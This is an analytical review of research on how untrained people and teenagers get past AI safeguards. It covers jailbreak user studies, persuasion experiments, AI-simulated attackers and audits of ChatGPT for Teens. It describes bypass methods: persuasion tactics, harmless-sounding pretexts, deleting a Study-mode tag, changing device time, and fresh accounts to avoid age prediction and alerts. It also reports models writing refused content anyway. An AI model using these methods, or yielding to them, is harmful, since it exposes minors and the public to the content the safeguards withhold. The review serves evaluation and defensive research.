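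Activity rose above that estimate on all three. One site, labeled Website A, had 737 more posts and 111 more newly active contributors a week than expected. A request board on the anonymous forum 4chan had about 3,300 more posts a week than expected. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from that board, 86% asked for fake sexual images, mostly of private individuals such as classmates and girlfriends.

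The study is strong evidence against a general fall in activity, but weaker evidence that MrDeepfakes users moved. The rise on Website A began in March, before either event. AI image tools were also spreading, which would increase the number of fakes without affecting the other kinds of pornography used for comparison. The increase also looks too large to come only from people who had posted on MrDeepfakes. An extra 111 contributors a week over the 23 weeks after the vote adds up to more than 2,500, but an earlier count found that only 1,880 people had ever posted media on MrDeepfakes. The 2,500 may include some people twice, because anyone returning after two months counted as newly active, and some MrDeepfakes visitors may have started posting only after they moved. But at least part of the growth probably came from people who had never posted on the closed site.

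### Apps that replace skill

In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026) studied how people get the means to make such images. They analysed 282,154 comments from 4chan and 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit forums, all from June to November 2025. The 4chan users mostly shared models and instructions for making images on their own computers, which takes some learning. On Reddit, the researchers focused on commercial apps that charge credits to turn an uploaded photo into a fake nude, and found 54.

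A customer of these apps pays for someone else's skill, as the buyer of a game cheat does. The customer also has no safeguard to defeat, because the app is made to produce the forbidden image. A test of how well a mainstream chatbot refuses such requests would not count this person.

The apps also give users a reason to recruit others. Of the 1,543 Reddit users who mentioned an app, two thirds posted a referral link, which could earn them credits. One post drew 380 replies with more referral links, some probably from bots. JailbreakChat relied on volunteers to tell newcomers what worked, whereas these companies reward people for promoting an app whether or not it works well.

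Asking strangers for an image seldom worked on 4chan. The researchers counted 17,702 requests and found a reply with an image or other resource for only 62 of them, or 0.4%. Their software missed some replies, but even if the true number were ten times higher, more than 96% of requests would have failed. People whose requests failed could then learn to make the images, buy an app or give up, but because most posts are anonymous, we can't tell from them how many did each.

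Some users did learn to make images. Among the few who posted under a name, 71 began by chatting or asking for things and later shared images they had made. Of these, 40 (56%) had previously exchanged messages with someone who taught others. Medeiros and colleagues see the teachers as a promising target for enforcement. They may be right, but the 56% would be more informative if compared with the share of users who had talked to a teacher among those who never made an image. If that share were also about half, the teaching might have made little difference.

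The study has two further hints of displacement. In May 2025, Civitai, a large site for sharing image models, removed models that imitated real people, and mentions of such resources on 4chan peaked in July and August. The data start on 9 June, so the peak can't be compared with the level before the removal. One user wrote that people had begun making celebrity models privately because of Civitai's ban, which is direct evidence that at least some carried on elsewhere.

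The second case involves the app that Reddit users mentioned most. In October, the app's owner changed the terms so that the owner could cancel users' credits, and mentions soon fell sharply. Medeiros and colleagues take this as a sign that companies can disrupt the trade. But people who no longer expect a reward have less reason to post links, even if they still use the app. Some users also said they had switched to a competitor.

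Sellers have begun to offer a similar shortcut for text. The security company Sophos found an uncensored AI service that could write malware, sold by subscription on a hacking forum as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude (Markovic, *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude*, September 2026). A subscriber who goes straight to such a service never tries to jailbreak ChatGPT or Claude, so OpenAI and Anthropic would have no record of an attempt.

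## Experiments with untrained people and simulated users

In a laboratory, researchers can record every failed attempt, while forum posts leave most of them out. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, asked 92 adults to get ChatGPT to write a believable fake news story, a request it was supposed to refuse. The success rates are out of date because the model was GPT-3.5, but the study is still useful because novices and experts attempted the same task.

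Participants first rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 10. The 46 who chose 5 or less counted as novices, and the other 46 as experts. All had used ChatGPT before. They could make as many attempts as they liked, each in a new conversation. Annotators scored every reply from 0 for a refusal to 3 for a detailed answer.

### Novices and experts at the same task

Most novices (39 of 46) began by asking directly for the story, and ChatGPT refused them all. Twenty-one then made small changes to the request, which didn't work either. Only 11 experts asked directly. Most experts imitated jailbreaks they already knew, often reusing the same keywords and character names.

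Many novices who kept going did get a story. Without seeing examples, they came up with some of the strategies the experts had copied, such as role play and disguising the purpose of the request. Yu and colleagues found the novices' versions more varied, possibly because known jailbreaks had influenced them less. Some novices claimed that the story would protect people, and each of them got at least one detailed story. The researchers had not seen this approach in the 448 published jailbreaks they had collected.

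Experts still did better. They were more likely to get a detailed answer and to succeed several times, while some novices got only refusals. The paper's abstract says that people often succeeded "regardless of their expertise", which is true only in the sense that novices could succeed too.

The participants made at least 766 failed attempts in total, an average of more than eight each. *Gandalf the Red* reports a similar figure for a password game, about eight prompts per session. Both groups were volunteers, so neither figure is a good guide to ordinary users' patience.

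Half of each group could also use ChatGPT to help write their prompts. This made no statistically significant difference to people's best scores (p = 0.116, although the published test statistic implies about 0.15 on the usual two-sided test). With 46 people who had access and 46 who didn't, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Nine participants asked ChatGPT to write a whole jailbreak for them, and it refused. It was more likely to help when asked to suggest an excuse or reword a draft.

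Automation made a bigger difference. Yu and colleagues gave the 766 failed prompts to a program in which one model rewrote each prompt and another scored the reply, for up to 100 rounds. It got 729 of them to work, so a tool could usually start from a novice's failed prompt and succeed. Software can also try many known jailbreaks on a few requests and keep whichever works best, so an untrained user doesn't have to choose one.

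Asking for a fake news story probably made the novices look more capable than they would have with other requests. When Yu and colleagues tested the published jailbreaks on three models, the models failed to refuse 31% to 40% of requests for misinformation, depending on the type of jailbreak, but only 4% to 16% of requests for explicit content. A novice who wanted explicit content would probably have needed more attempts or given up. The participants were all between 18 and 45, and some may have misjudged their own expertise, which would make the difference between the groups less clear.

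### A contest to draw out bias

In a press release titled *Lay intuition as effective at jailbreaking AI chatbots as technical methods*, Penn State University makes the stronger claim that everyday users' strategies were "just as effective" as experts' technical ones at drawing biased answers from AI models. The study behind it, *Hey GPT, Can You be More Racist?* (Guo, Venkit and colleagues, 2024), does not compare the two. A conference version of the study, *Exposing AI Bias by Crowdsourcing*, appeared in 2025.

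Guo and colleagues analysed a contest held at a university in 2023. Over 20 days, 52 students and staff competed for prizes of up to $1,000 by submitting 75 prompts, most of them tried on ChatGPT. The researchers converted 66 of the prompts into a standard form, ran them repeatedly on nine models, and counted 53 (80%) as reproducible.

The test for reproducibility was lenient. A prompt that asked for a piece of writing passed if a single reply from any of the nine models was biased. Each prompt ran at least ten times per model, so a prompt that produced bias in only 1% of runs would pass more often than not. The other 35 prompts made a model choose between two options, such as two job candidates, and passed if any model chose the same option about 70% of the time or more. A consistent choice isn't always a biased one, and the model could not decline to choose.

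The contest also collected only successes, so it can't be used to calculate how often amateurs' attempts succeed. Many of the prompts may not have had to get past a safeguard, since chatbots often answer questions about which candidate to hire. But one participant reported getting past a content filter by presenting a request as research, a strategy also found in published jailbreaks.

The results are better evidence that amateurs find failures experts haven't looked for. The winning entry showed that models judged people with clear skin more trustworthy than people with acne. Like the novices in the fake news experiment, the contestants were useful because they tried different things. But they were not a random sample of the public. They also posted their entries in a shared channel, so later entrants could copy earlier ones.

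### Persuasion without technical tricks

An amateur who has never seen a jailbreak still knows how to flatter someone or claim to be in a hurry. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such tactics work on AI models. The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash how to make six regulated substances, using seven principles of persuasion described by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author of the paper. Each persuasive prompt had a control of similar length and tone without the tactic. They ran every combination 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations.

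| Principle | What it draws on | Compliance without it | Compliance with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Having agreed to something easier | 47% | 83% |
| Unity | Shared identity | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof | What other people do | 57% | 76% |
| Authority | Deference to experts | 25% | 35% |
| Scarcity | Time pressure | 54% | 63% |
| Liking | Praise | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | Returning a favour | 24% | 31% |
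| All | | 35.3% | 51.3% |

Persuasive prompts raised the overall compliance rate from 35.3% to 51.3%, making compliance 1.45 times as likely. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, a persuasive prompt was enough to "more than double the odds" of compliance, which many readers will take to mean twice as likely. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so they rose from 0.55 (35.3 to 64.7) to 1.05 (51.3 to 48.7), a ratio of 1.93, or slightly less than double. An analysis that compared results within each model and substance would normally give a somewhat higher ratio, which may be where the phrase comes from.

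Compliance also included partial answers, which named ingredients but left out details such as quantities and temperatures. The researchers chose substances that the models had sometimes helped with and sometimes refused in a pilot test. That is a sensible way to detect an effect, but the 35.3% therefore doesn't show how well these models withhold dangerous information in general. Persuasion might have no effect on requests that a model always refuses.

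In the conversations without persuasion, compliance rates ranged from 19% to 57%, even though the models and substances were the same throughout. That 38-point gap is larger than the effect of any tactic, and it comes from how the researchers presented the request, for example as a conversation or as a message between computer programs. Someone who keeps rewording a request may therefore gain more from a lucky change of format than from persuasion. Repetition could help as much. If every plain request had the same 35.3% chance of success, at least one of two requests would succeed 58% of the time, more often than a single persuasive request. The true figure would be lower, because the chances varied so much.

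The effect was weaker than in *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), where compliance rose from 33.4% to 72.1% across 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, an odds ratio of about 5.2. But that model was smaller and didn't reason before answering, and one of the two requests was only to insult the user. Some of the difference may come from the easier task rather than better safeguards.

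Meincke and colleagues conclude that using these tactics takes no special expertise. People use them every day, but specialists in persuasion wrote the prompts in this study, and obvious versions now work less well. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan (2026), for *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, that newer models comply far less often when they detect a tactic. To create time pressure, the researchers had to hide the deadline among routine technical details. An amateur who just says "hurry" might do worse than one who asks politely.

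After a refusal, many people would ask for a bit less. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested this on nine models. Each model first received an extreme request for an opinion about a group of institutions, which it usually refused, and then a milder one. Claude Opus 5 complied with the milder request 29.3% of the time when it came first and 65.8% when it followed the extreme one. Compliance fell from 24.7% to 1.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 58.8% to 43.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Whether asking for less helps an amateur can therefore depend on the chatbot.

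These were mild requests for opinions. Asking for less did not significantly help on any of the six models tested when the refused requests came from public safety tests, which mostly sought something usable, such as instructions or code. Asking for an explanation instead did help. Jordan rewrote 265 refused requests for usable material as requests for an explanation of the same topic, and the models answered 263 of them every time. An explanation might satisfy a curious teenager, but it would not give the instructions to someone who wanted them.

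### When a model plays the user

Testing people is slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use simulated users, which are AI models instructed to play the user in a test conversation. In *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs*, Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues (2026) had one model press another for essays against scientific or historical consensus. Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3.5-397B and Grok 4.20 played both roles in every combination. Each pair had ten conversations per topic, for a total of 540, and the simulated user sent five messages in each conversation.

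The simulated user had short instructions to defend a given claim and make a new argument each turn, with a suggestion to try a fictional framing if the other model kept refusing. A conversation counted as a success if any of the five replies contained a persuasive, one-sided essay, even with a disclaimer.

| Claim the essay had to defend | Successes in 90 conversations | Best result for any pair of models |
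|---|---|---|
| Evolution is false | 53 | 10 of 10 |
| The Earth is flat | 49 | 10 of 10 |
| Humans are not changing the climate | 31 | 10 of 10 |
| Racial groups differ in innate intelligence | 11 | 4 of 10 |
| Vaccines are unsafe | 10 | 5 of 10 |
| The Holocaust did not happen | 1 | 1 of 10 |

The safeguards appeared to do best on Holocaust denial partly because some simulated users wouldn't make the request. Nogueira and colleagues checked the opening messages and found that Qwen never asked for the essay, while Opus asked 83% of the time and Grok every time. None of the roughly 55 conversations in which Opus or Grok asked succeeded, though that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 5% (at 95% confidence). Qwen also asked for the essay on race and intelligence in only 13 of 30 conversations. A low success rate is a sign of a strong safeguard only if the simulated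 user tried, which has to be checked first.

Some of the successes also needed little persuasion. Opus produced an essay in 17% of its first replies, although the paper describes these as essays the models refuse when asked directly. In several conversations about the climate, Opus wrote the essay only with a note saying that it was one-sided. A user can delete the note, but it at least warns a 13-year-old who reads it.

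Nogueira and colleagues then tested weaker simulated users against Qwen3.5-397B. The weakest, an older and much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, succeeded in 10% of its conversations, compared with 40% for Opus. But three models from the newer Qwen3.5 family did about equally well (27% to 28%), even though the largest had roughly a hundred times as many parameters as the smallest. On the flat Earth, the smallest succeeded ten times and the largest seven. Changing the target mattered more than changing the simulated user. When Qwen2.5-7B was the target, every simulated user averaged a success rate of at least 78%, which supports the earlier point that an amateur can gain more by switching services than by improving their arguments.

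The paper argues that testing with a weak simulated user understates a model's vulnerability, and that the simulated attacker should be as capable as the model itself. That makes sense if the concern is one AI agent manipulating another, or a skilled person with AI help. But a weak simulated user might be closer to a real amateur, so it could be the better test for amateur attacks.

### Does a simulated user behave like an amateur?

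A frontier model is a poor match for a novice's skill because it writes fluently, knows the subject and can produce a fresh argument on request. When Qwen kept refusing, Opus wrote that other AI systems routinely handled such requests and suggested that a refusal was a kind of censorship. Its instructions mentioned neither argument. Most of the novices in the fake news experiment, by contrast, began by just asking. The simulated users also had a method from the start, the fictional framing, which a novice would have had to discover or copy. Grok rarely used it, which may be one reason it succeeded in only 12% of its conversations, compared with 41% for Opus.

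Simulated users can also be less persistent than real people. A model doesn't get tired or bored, but Nogueira and colleagues' experiment stopped it after five messages, whereas the people in the fake news experiment failed more than eight times each on average and started a new conversation every time. Starting again matters because it removes the earlier refusals, and in Nogueira and colleagues' study, continuing the same conversation soon stopped helping. The share of conversations with an essay rose from 6% after the first turn to 22% after the second and 26% after the third, but the last two turns added only about two points.

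Patience could make up for a lack of skill on some topics. Against Qwen3.5-397B, the weakest simulated user got an essay denying evolution in three of ten conversations, while Opus got one in nine of ten. If each new conversation had the same 30% chance of success, the weakest user would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in seven conversations. On climate change, it failed in all ten conversations, while Opus succeeded in four, so there is less reason to think patience would have been enough.

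A simulated user also can't borrow someone else's account or switch to a different chatbot unless the test's designers build those options in. It doesn't give up, so researchers can't use it to measure how many people would stop trying after a refusal.

Studies that compare simulated users with real ones have mostly looked at more ordinary tasks. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on a customer-service test in which an AI agent handles flight bookings and shop orders. Both played the customer in the same 165 tasks, with the same agent. The similarity score, from 0 to 100, was based on the customers' behaviour, how often the tasks succeeded and how the customers rated the agent. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, while the best simulated user scored 76.0.

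The simulated customers were too polite and too alike. They tended to give all their details at the start, and when the agent made a mistake they quietly adjusted, while real people objected. This made the agent look more successful than it was with real people. More capable models weren't reliably better at imitating customers, except among OpenAI's GPT models. Four models trained to imitate users or behave more like people scored between 46.9 and 67.2, below most of the general-purpose models for which Zhou and colleagues give full results.

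A tester can't assume that the same bias applies to safeguards. In customer service, both sides want the booking to go through, so a cooperative customer makes the agent's job easier. When a chatbot is supposed to refuse, a cooperative simulated user may accept the refusal and make the safeguard look stronger than it is. A simulated user told to keep arguing, like those in Nogueira and colleagues' study, may make it look weaker. The error depends on the instructions as well as the model, and researchers would have to give real amateurs the same task to learn whether the test overstates or understates the safeguard's strength.

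Even the choice of model to play the user can change the result. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that the same agent's success rate differed by almost nine percentage points depending on whether Claude Sonnet 3.7 or Sonnet 4.5 played the customer. On tasks of similar difficulty, success rates with simulated customers differed from those with people in the United States by about 15 points on average. A difference of that size could hide a real improvement in a safeguard or falsely suggest one.

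*SimulatorArena* (2025) reaches the more optimistic conclusion that simulated users based on detailed profiles can be "an effective, low-cost substitute" for people in evaluating AI assistants. Both views can be right if simulated users are better at ranking assistants than at predicting how often each will succeed. A developer comparing two versions of a filter mainly needs the ranking. But estimating how many teenagers will get past the filter requires the actual rate, and an error of 15 points would then matter a great deal.

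Such an estimate also needs the right mix of users. People differ in skill and patience, so a thousand perfect copies of a typical user would still give the wrong answer. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) is, by its own account, the first work to measure how well simulated users reproduce the whole spread of real behaviour. It groups real and simulated users by what they do and compares the sizes of the groups. A similar comparison for safeguards could show whether the simulated users include enough who quit after one refusal and enough who try thirty times.

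*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) notes that direct comparisons between simulated and real users are still scarce. The fake news experiment would be one place to start for people trying to get around a safeguard, since its records include each participant's prompts, the replies and the times. A researcher could give simulated novices the same task and compare the two groups on how many people start by asking directly, how many attempts they make, and how many never succeed.

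### Simulated children

*Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (2025) uses simulated children of different ages because asking real children to draw harmful replies out of a chatbot could harm them. To check that the simulated children were realistic, the study compared their language with what is typical of each age and asked experts to assess them.

Other studies have mostly relied on adults' judgments. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), a model played children aged 7 to 11 who asked follow-up questions over five turns. Three adults rated 100 of these questions and found 70% clearly child-like, 26% slightly off and 4% not child-like at all. That is decent for single questions, but if each question were independent, only about 17% of five-question conversations would be clearly child-like throughout.

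*SAFE-Teen* (November 2026), a study of conversations about mental health, asked clinicians how realistic its simulated teenagers were. When GPT-5.6 Terra played the teenagers, clinicians rated them "very realistic" in 7 of 12 assessments and "mostly realistic" in the other five. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini received four "very realistic" ratings, seven "mostly realistic" and one "mixed". The researchers chose Terra, although 12 ratings for each model are too few to show that it was more realistic.

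Clinicians who work with teenagers can tell whether a message sounds like a teenager's. They find it much harder to judge whether a real 14-year-old would have sent another message after the third refusal or closed the app and asked a friend. A test of persistence depends more on getting that decision right than on realistic spelling and slang.

Some models are reluctant to ask for harmful content, which also affects simulations of children. *LLM Safety for Children* (2025) had Mistral-7B-Instruct play 560 child and adult users, partly because this small model was less censored than others. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* checked 500 of its simulated child's messages and found no refusals. Both precautions are sensible, but a model chosen for being less censored may not be the one that sounds most like a child.

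Simulated users can also be more capable than the people they represent. In *TutorUp* (2025), a study of training for online tutors, two participants complained that the simulated students were "too smart" and "lacked complexity". The researchers found that the models sometimes failed to reproduce the illogical and unpredictable behaviour of young students who weren't paying attention. A chatbot may respond differently to a child who misspells a request, changes the subject and comes back to it ten minutes later than to a simulated child who asks five neat questions in a row.

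Data from real children would help, but *Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents* (2026) reports that no one has systematically studied how to extract age-specific skills from such data and build them into an AI agent. Until someone does, a simulated 12-year-old will mostly reflect what a model learned from text about children, much of it written by adults.

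## Product audits by researchers posing as children

In a persona audit, researchers, rather than a model, pose as a particular kind of user, such as a 13-year-old. They sign up, go through the settings and use the product as that user might. Watchdog groups run these audits, and companies seem to run them on each other's products. *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts* (Ticong, 2026) describes reports that Meta's contractors used fake teen accounts to try high-risk prompts on rival chatbots.

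Common Sense Media, a US group that campaigns for children's safety online, published a large audit of this kind in October 2026. Its Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI had launched on 18 August for users aged 13 to 17. The institute's report, *ChatGPT for Teens*, describes the product as a set of settings, instructions, filters and interface features that ChatGPT turns on for accounts it classifies as teenagers', rather than a separate app or model. Testing only the underlying model would miss most of these features, and couldn't show whether a parent's schedule is enforced or whether a 13-year-old gets the teen version at all.

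According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *How we conduct AI risk assessments*, its researchers map a product's features, then adopt personas that range from curious to vulnerable to provocative. Where they can, they use accounts registered to children, with the protections switched on. They often send the same prompt several times.

The testers had already tested ChatGPT between 13 July and 17 August, and they repeated the tests between 25 August and 28 September to compare results from before and after the launch. They sent more than 4,000 prompts, split about evenly between the two periods. They entered an age when they created each account, and ChatGPT never required proof. The institute acknowledges that the comparison can't separate the effect of the teen features from that of any change OpenAI made to the model over the same weeks.

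The institute gave the product its worst rating, "Unacceptable Risk". That rating depends heavily on how often ChatGPT failed to refer a teenager in crisis to help, so it is a poor measure of how easily teenagers get around the safeguards. The testers' results for individual features are a better measure. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) points out that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates, though the institute says that funders have no influence over its results.

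### Defaults and locks

Study mode, ChatGPT's tutoring feature, gives hints and asks questions instead of supplying answers. A parent whose account is linked to a teenager's can set Study Hours, during which new chats start in this mode. ChatGPT does this by putting a tag at the front of the teenager's messages. The testers found that a teenager could return to ordinary ChatGPT by deleting the tag once in each chat. ChatGPT then completed every assignment the testers gave it.

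A teenager could also get answers without deleting the tag. When testers asked ChatGPT to do an assignment in Study mode, it often showed a menu with the option "Show me the answer". The menu appeared in 43% of responses on a 13-year-old's account with Study Hours on, and in 90% on a 17-year-old's account with no linked parent. ChatGPT occasionally still declined to do the whole assignment after a tester chose that option.

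Outside Study mode, the new safeguard was a homework reminder. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) said reminders would detect when a teenager was taking a shortcut and "redirect them toward Study Mode". ChatGPT usually recognised homework, showing the reminder in 91% of the test runs, but it still did the homework in all 80 runs, compared with about 80% of runs before the launch. That increase is too large to be chance, but a change in the model could explain it as well as the new features could. The runs covered only an eighth-grade problem set on Pythagoras's theorem and a high-school history essay, so the result may not hold for other subjects.

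OpenAI told Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*, that it intentionally lets users leave Study mode during Study Hours. The company said it had consulted education experts and teenagers, and had chosen a flexible design over a hard parental lock. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* also says that Study Hours "do not block access to ChatGPT". They apply only to new conversations in the main part of the product.

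It is debatable whether deleting the tag is circumvention. A default changes what happens if the user does nothing, while a lock is supposed to hold when the user tries to get past it. OpenAI built Study Hours as a default and described it as one. But the setting is in the same menu as Quiet Hours, which do lock a teenager out, and a parent who sets both could easily assume that both are enforced. A tester has to decide whether to judge the setting as a default or a lock before counting a failure. Study Hours failed completely as a lock, but they might succeed as a default if most teenagers leave the tag alone. A tester who always deletes the tag can't find out whether they do.

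Defaults can work on people who don't care enough to change them, just as some children give up on an age check because it takes too much effort. A mildly curious 14-year-old might likewise accept a hint instead of the answer, but one with an assignment due in fifteen minutes probably won't, and that is when a parent would most want the setting to work.

Quiet Hours lock teenagers out of ChatGPT for a scheduled period, during which testers could not open a chat or remove a tag. However, the audit found that ChatGPT took the time from the device, so a teenager could get back in by changing a device setting. The institute recommends enforcing the parent's own schedule instead. That fix would leave the rest of the feature unchanged, whereas turning Study Hours into a lock would mean changing what OpenAI intends them to do.

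Either the parent or the teenager can also unlink the two accounts at any time, which removes the parent's control over the settings. OpenAI notifies the parent when a teenager unlinks. This may deter teenagers who fear trouble at home, but it doesn't stop them from using a second account that the parent doesn't know about.

### Chatbot age prediction

A teenager who gives an adult's birth date at sign-up is not placed in the teen version. Surveys suggest that this is the most common way to get past an age check. To counter it, OpenAI estimates users' ages from their behavior. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) says that a model uses how long an account has existed, when the user is active, how usage changes over time and what age the user gave. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists general conversation topics. If the model estimates that the user is under 18, the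 account moves into the teen version even if the user claimed to be older.

The institute's testers tried to trigger this on several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 new chats, both during and after school hours. They wrote about puberty, locker combinations, middle-school homework and needing a parent's permission, and eventually said they were 13. ChatGPT's replies took account of their age, but none of the accounts moved to the teen version.

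OpenAI replied that it deliberately looks for several signals, and that a prediction can take up to two weeks. The test therefore stopped halfway through that period. The company told Fried that users get some extra content protections in the meantime, though weaker ones than in the teen version, but the testers saw no sign of these protections.

The reply makes the test less conclusive, but it is also an admission that a 13-year-old can spend two weeks in the adult version. If the two weeks restart with each new account, a child who keeps opening accounts may never reach the end of that period. Researchers would have to test this, because account age is one of the signals, and a string of new accounts might make the model more likely to judge that the user is a minor.

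OpenAI's system classed minors as adults in roughly 12% of cases, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by The Decoder, so age prediction seems to work often. At that rate, four independent test accounts would all pass as adults only about once in 5,000 tries. The accounts were hardly independent, since the same team ran them with similar scripts, but why all four passed still needs explaining. The 12% may describe accounts with a longer history. The testers may also have been unconvincing as teenagers. They could talk about locker combinations but couldn't fake months of a teenager's habits, and the model may have given more weight to behaviour that still looked adult.

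The Decoder puts the number of underage users at about 100 million a week, so a 12% error rate would leave about 12 million of them in the adult version. A stricter system would misclassify more adults, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults have already been put in teen mode. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, most of them adults, so wrongly moving 1% of the adults would affect around nine million people.

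Adults misclassified as minors can prove their age to an outside company, Persona, with a live selfie or an identity document. OpenAI then stops running age prediction on the account. This is reasonable for adults, but a teenager who got past Persona with an older brother's help would face no further check.

ChatGPT could reply to a user as if they were 13 while still classing the account as an adult's, which seems odd. *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (2026) proposes a way to close that gap using the dialogue alone. The method first decides whether to estimate the speaker's age at all, then judges whether the speaker is a minor, giving a confidence score and evidence from the conversation. This could work much faster than an estimate based on two weeks of usage patterns. It would also be easier to fool, because a child could learn which details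 gave them away, such as mentions of school, and leave them out.

The testers compared teen-version accounts registered to 13- and 17-year-olds and could not detect any difference in language, complexity or topics. A child would therefore benefit from lying about their age only by claiming to be an adult.

### Refusals and innocent pretexts

ChatGPT's refusals held up much better than its study features. It refused every request for romantic or sexual role play, before and after the launch. It also generally withheld methods of self-harm and plans for restrictive eating, including when the tester's persona kept asking.

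ChatGPT's safeguards had some gaps. It rejected open declarations of romance but played along with some questions that assumed a relationship. In two violent role plays, it stated a limit and then wrote the scene anyway. A teenager could get these responses without any trick, by continuing as if ChatGPT hadn't refused.

An earlier audit found refusals much easier to overcome. In August 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, published tests of ChatGPT. Its *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* describes three accounts that simulated 13-year-olds. When ChatGPT refused a harmful request, the researchers could easily get the information by saying it was for a presentation or a friend, according to KPUG's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*. ChatGPT also frequently gave helpful information, such as a crisis line number.

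Claiming a harmless purpose takes no technical knowledge, and some of the novices in the fake news experiment thought of it on their own. Children often do it with adults. It is also hard to block, because some teenagers really are preparing a presentation on drugs. A safeguard can avoid the problem by checking what the answer would contain instead of why the user wants it, but it will then refuse some honest students.

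CCDH reported that the most serious kinds of harmful text appeared after 65 and 72 minutes. These times measure something different from the expert hours that red teams report, because they depend on when the researchers chose to raise each subject. A child who opened with the same subject might have got the text sooner, or might have met a firmer refusal.

OpenAI told CCDH that conversations may begin harmlessly and "shift into more sensitive territory", and said its work was continuing. It did not say when it would fix the problems, according to FOX 29's *ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to teens in watchdog test, new report finds*. The company has since added parental controls, age prediction and the teen version.

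The 2026 testers also tried innocent pretexts. One persona presented a refused request first as schoolwork and then as a household question. ChatGPT generally withheld such information, so these pretexts probably work less often than they did in 2025. The size of the improvement is unknown because the two groups used different scripts and the institute doesn't report a success rate for pretexts.

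### Weakening over long conversations

In November 2025, Common Sense Media published an assessment of mental health support from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, carried out with a laboratory at Stanford Medicine. The chatbots had become better at handling explicit mentions of suicide and self-harm, and they often gave appropriate answers in short exchanges. In longer conversations, their performance "degraded dramatically" (Common Sense Media, *AI Risk Assessment*, 2025). They missed hints and got distracted, and their safeguards weakened.

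A test that sends one message and scores one reply would have missed this. The short conversations in Nogueira and colleagues' study, where the simulated user kept demanding the same essay, might have missed it too. A teenager might talk for an hour and mention something worrying only in passing.

Long conversations also produce more failures because they contain more replies, even if the safeguard never weakens. To show that a safeguard has weakened, testers would have to compare its failure rates early and late in a conversation, using similar messages. If safeguards do weaken, a developer could help by limiting the length of a chat or restoring the original instructions partway through, but neither would do much good if safeguards fail at a constant rate.

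Starting new chats often can also weaken a safeguard that counts messages. ChatGPT for Teens is supposed to suggest breaks, but in nearly 2,000 prompts the testers saw only two suggestions, both in chats with more than 150 messages. In three-hour sessions with close to 400 prompts spread over several chats, they saw none. The feature seems to track each chat separately, so a teenager who often starts new ones may never see a suggestion.

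Memory can carry information from one chat to the next, but a user may be able to remove it. After describing alarming symptoms to ChatGPT, one tester claimed to have been joking and asked it to forget them. ChatGPT said it had removed them from its memory but still recommended that the user talk to an adult. If later replies depend on that memory, a teenager can erase the information that would have made those replies more careful.

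### How parental alerts treat persistence

Parents with linked accounts can receive an alert if OpenAI finds signs of serious danger in a teenager's conversations. To see how much it took to trigger one, the institute had testers play teenagers in crisis on more than a dozen new accounts, talking to ChatGPT for between five minutes and an hour. No alerts arrived. In the broader tests, which lasted weeks, four alerts arrived, all for accounts that had discussed sensitive subjects at length.

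The institute concludes that alerts seem to depend more on an account's history than on how serious any one message is. If so, monitoring would eventually flag a teenager who kept returning to a subject on the same account, but would miss one who raised it for the first time or moved between accounts.

OpenAI objected that alerts don't work until accounts have been linked for about three hours, and that much of the testing took place before then. The institute answered that some of its accounts had been linked for longer. Fowler (2026), writing for Common Sense Media in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, says that the testers also saw failures well after the three-hour mark. The institute doesn't say how many accounts had passed that mark, so it is unclear how much the objection weakens the test. OpenAI has since mentioned the delay on its help page, which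 also says that trained reviewers check most concerns before an alert goes out.

The results also fit a simpler explanation than account history, which is that alerts are rare on every account. After the launch, one account received two alerts across 251 prompts that psychiatrists had marked as needing a crisis resource, a rate of about 0.8%. If every such message had that same chance of setting off an alert on any account, and the test on new accounts contained 240 of them, there would still be a 15% chance of seeing no alerts. In that case, opening a new account would not help a teenager avoid monitoring. Testers could separate the two explanations by sending the same messages from old and new accounts, all linked for at least a day.

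### From the tester to real teenagers

Having an adult play the child affects tests of some safeguards more than others. Deleting the tag that starts Study mode works the same way for any user, so one successful test is enough to show that a 13-year-old could do it too. Age prediction responds to behaviour, so a tester who doesn't act like a 13-year-old may get a result that no real 13-year-old would. Refusals fall in between, because they may depend partly on how childlike the messages are.

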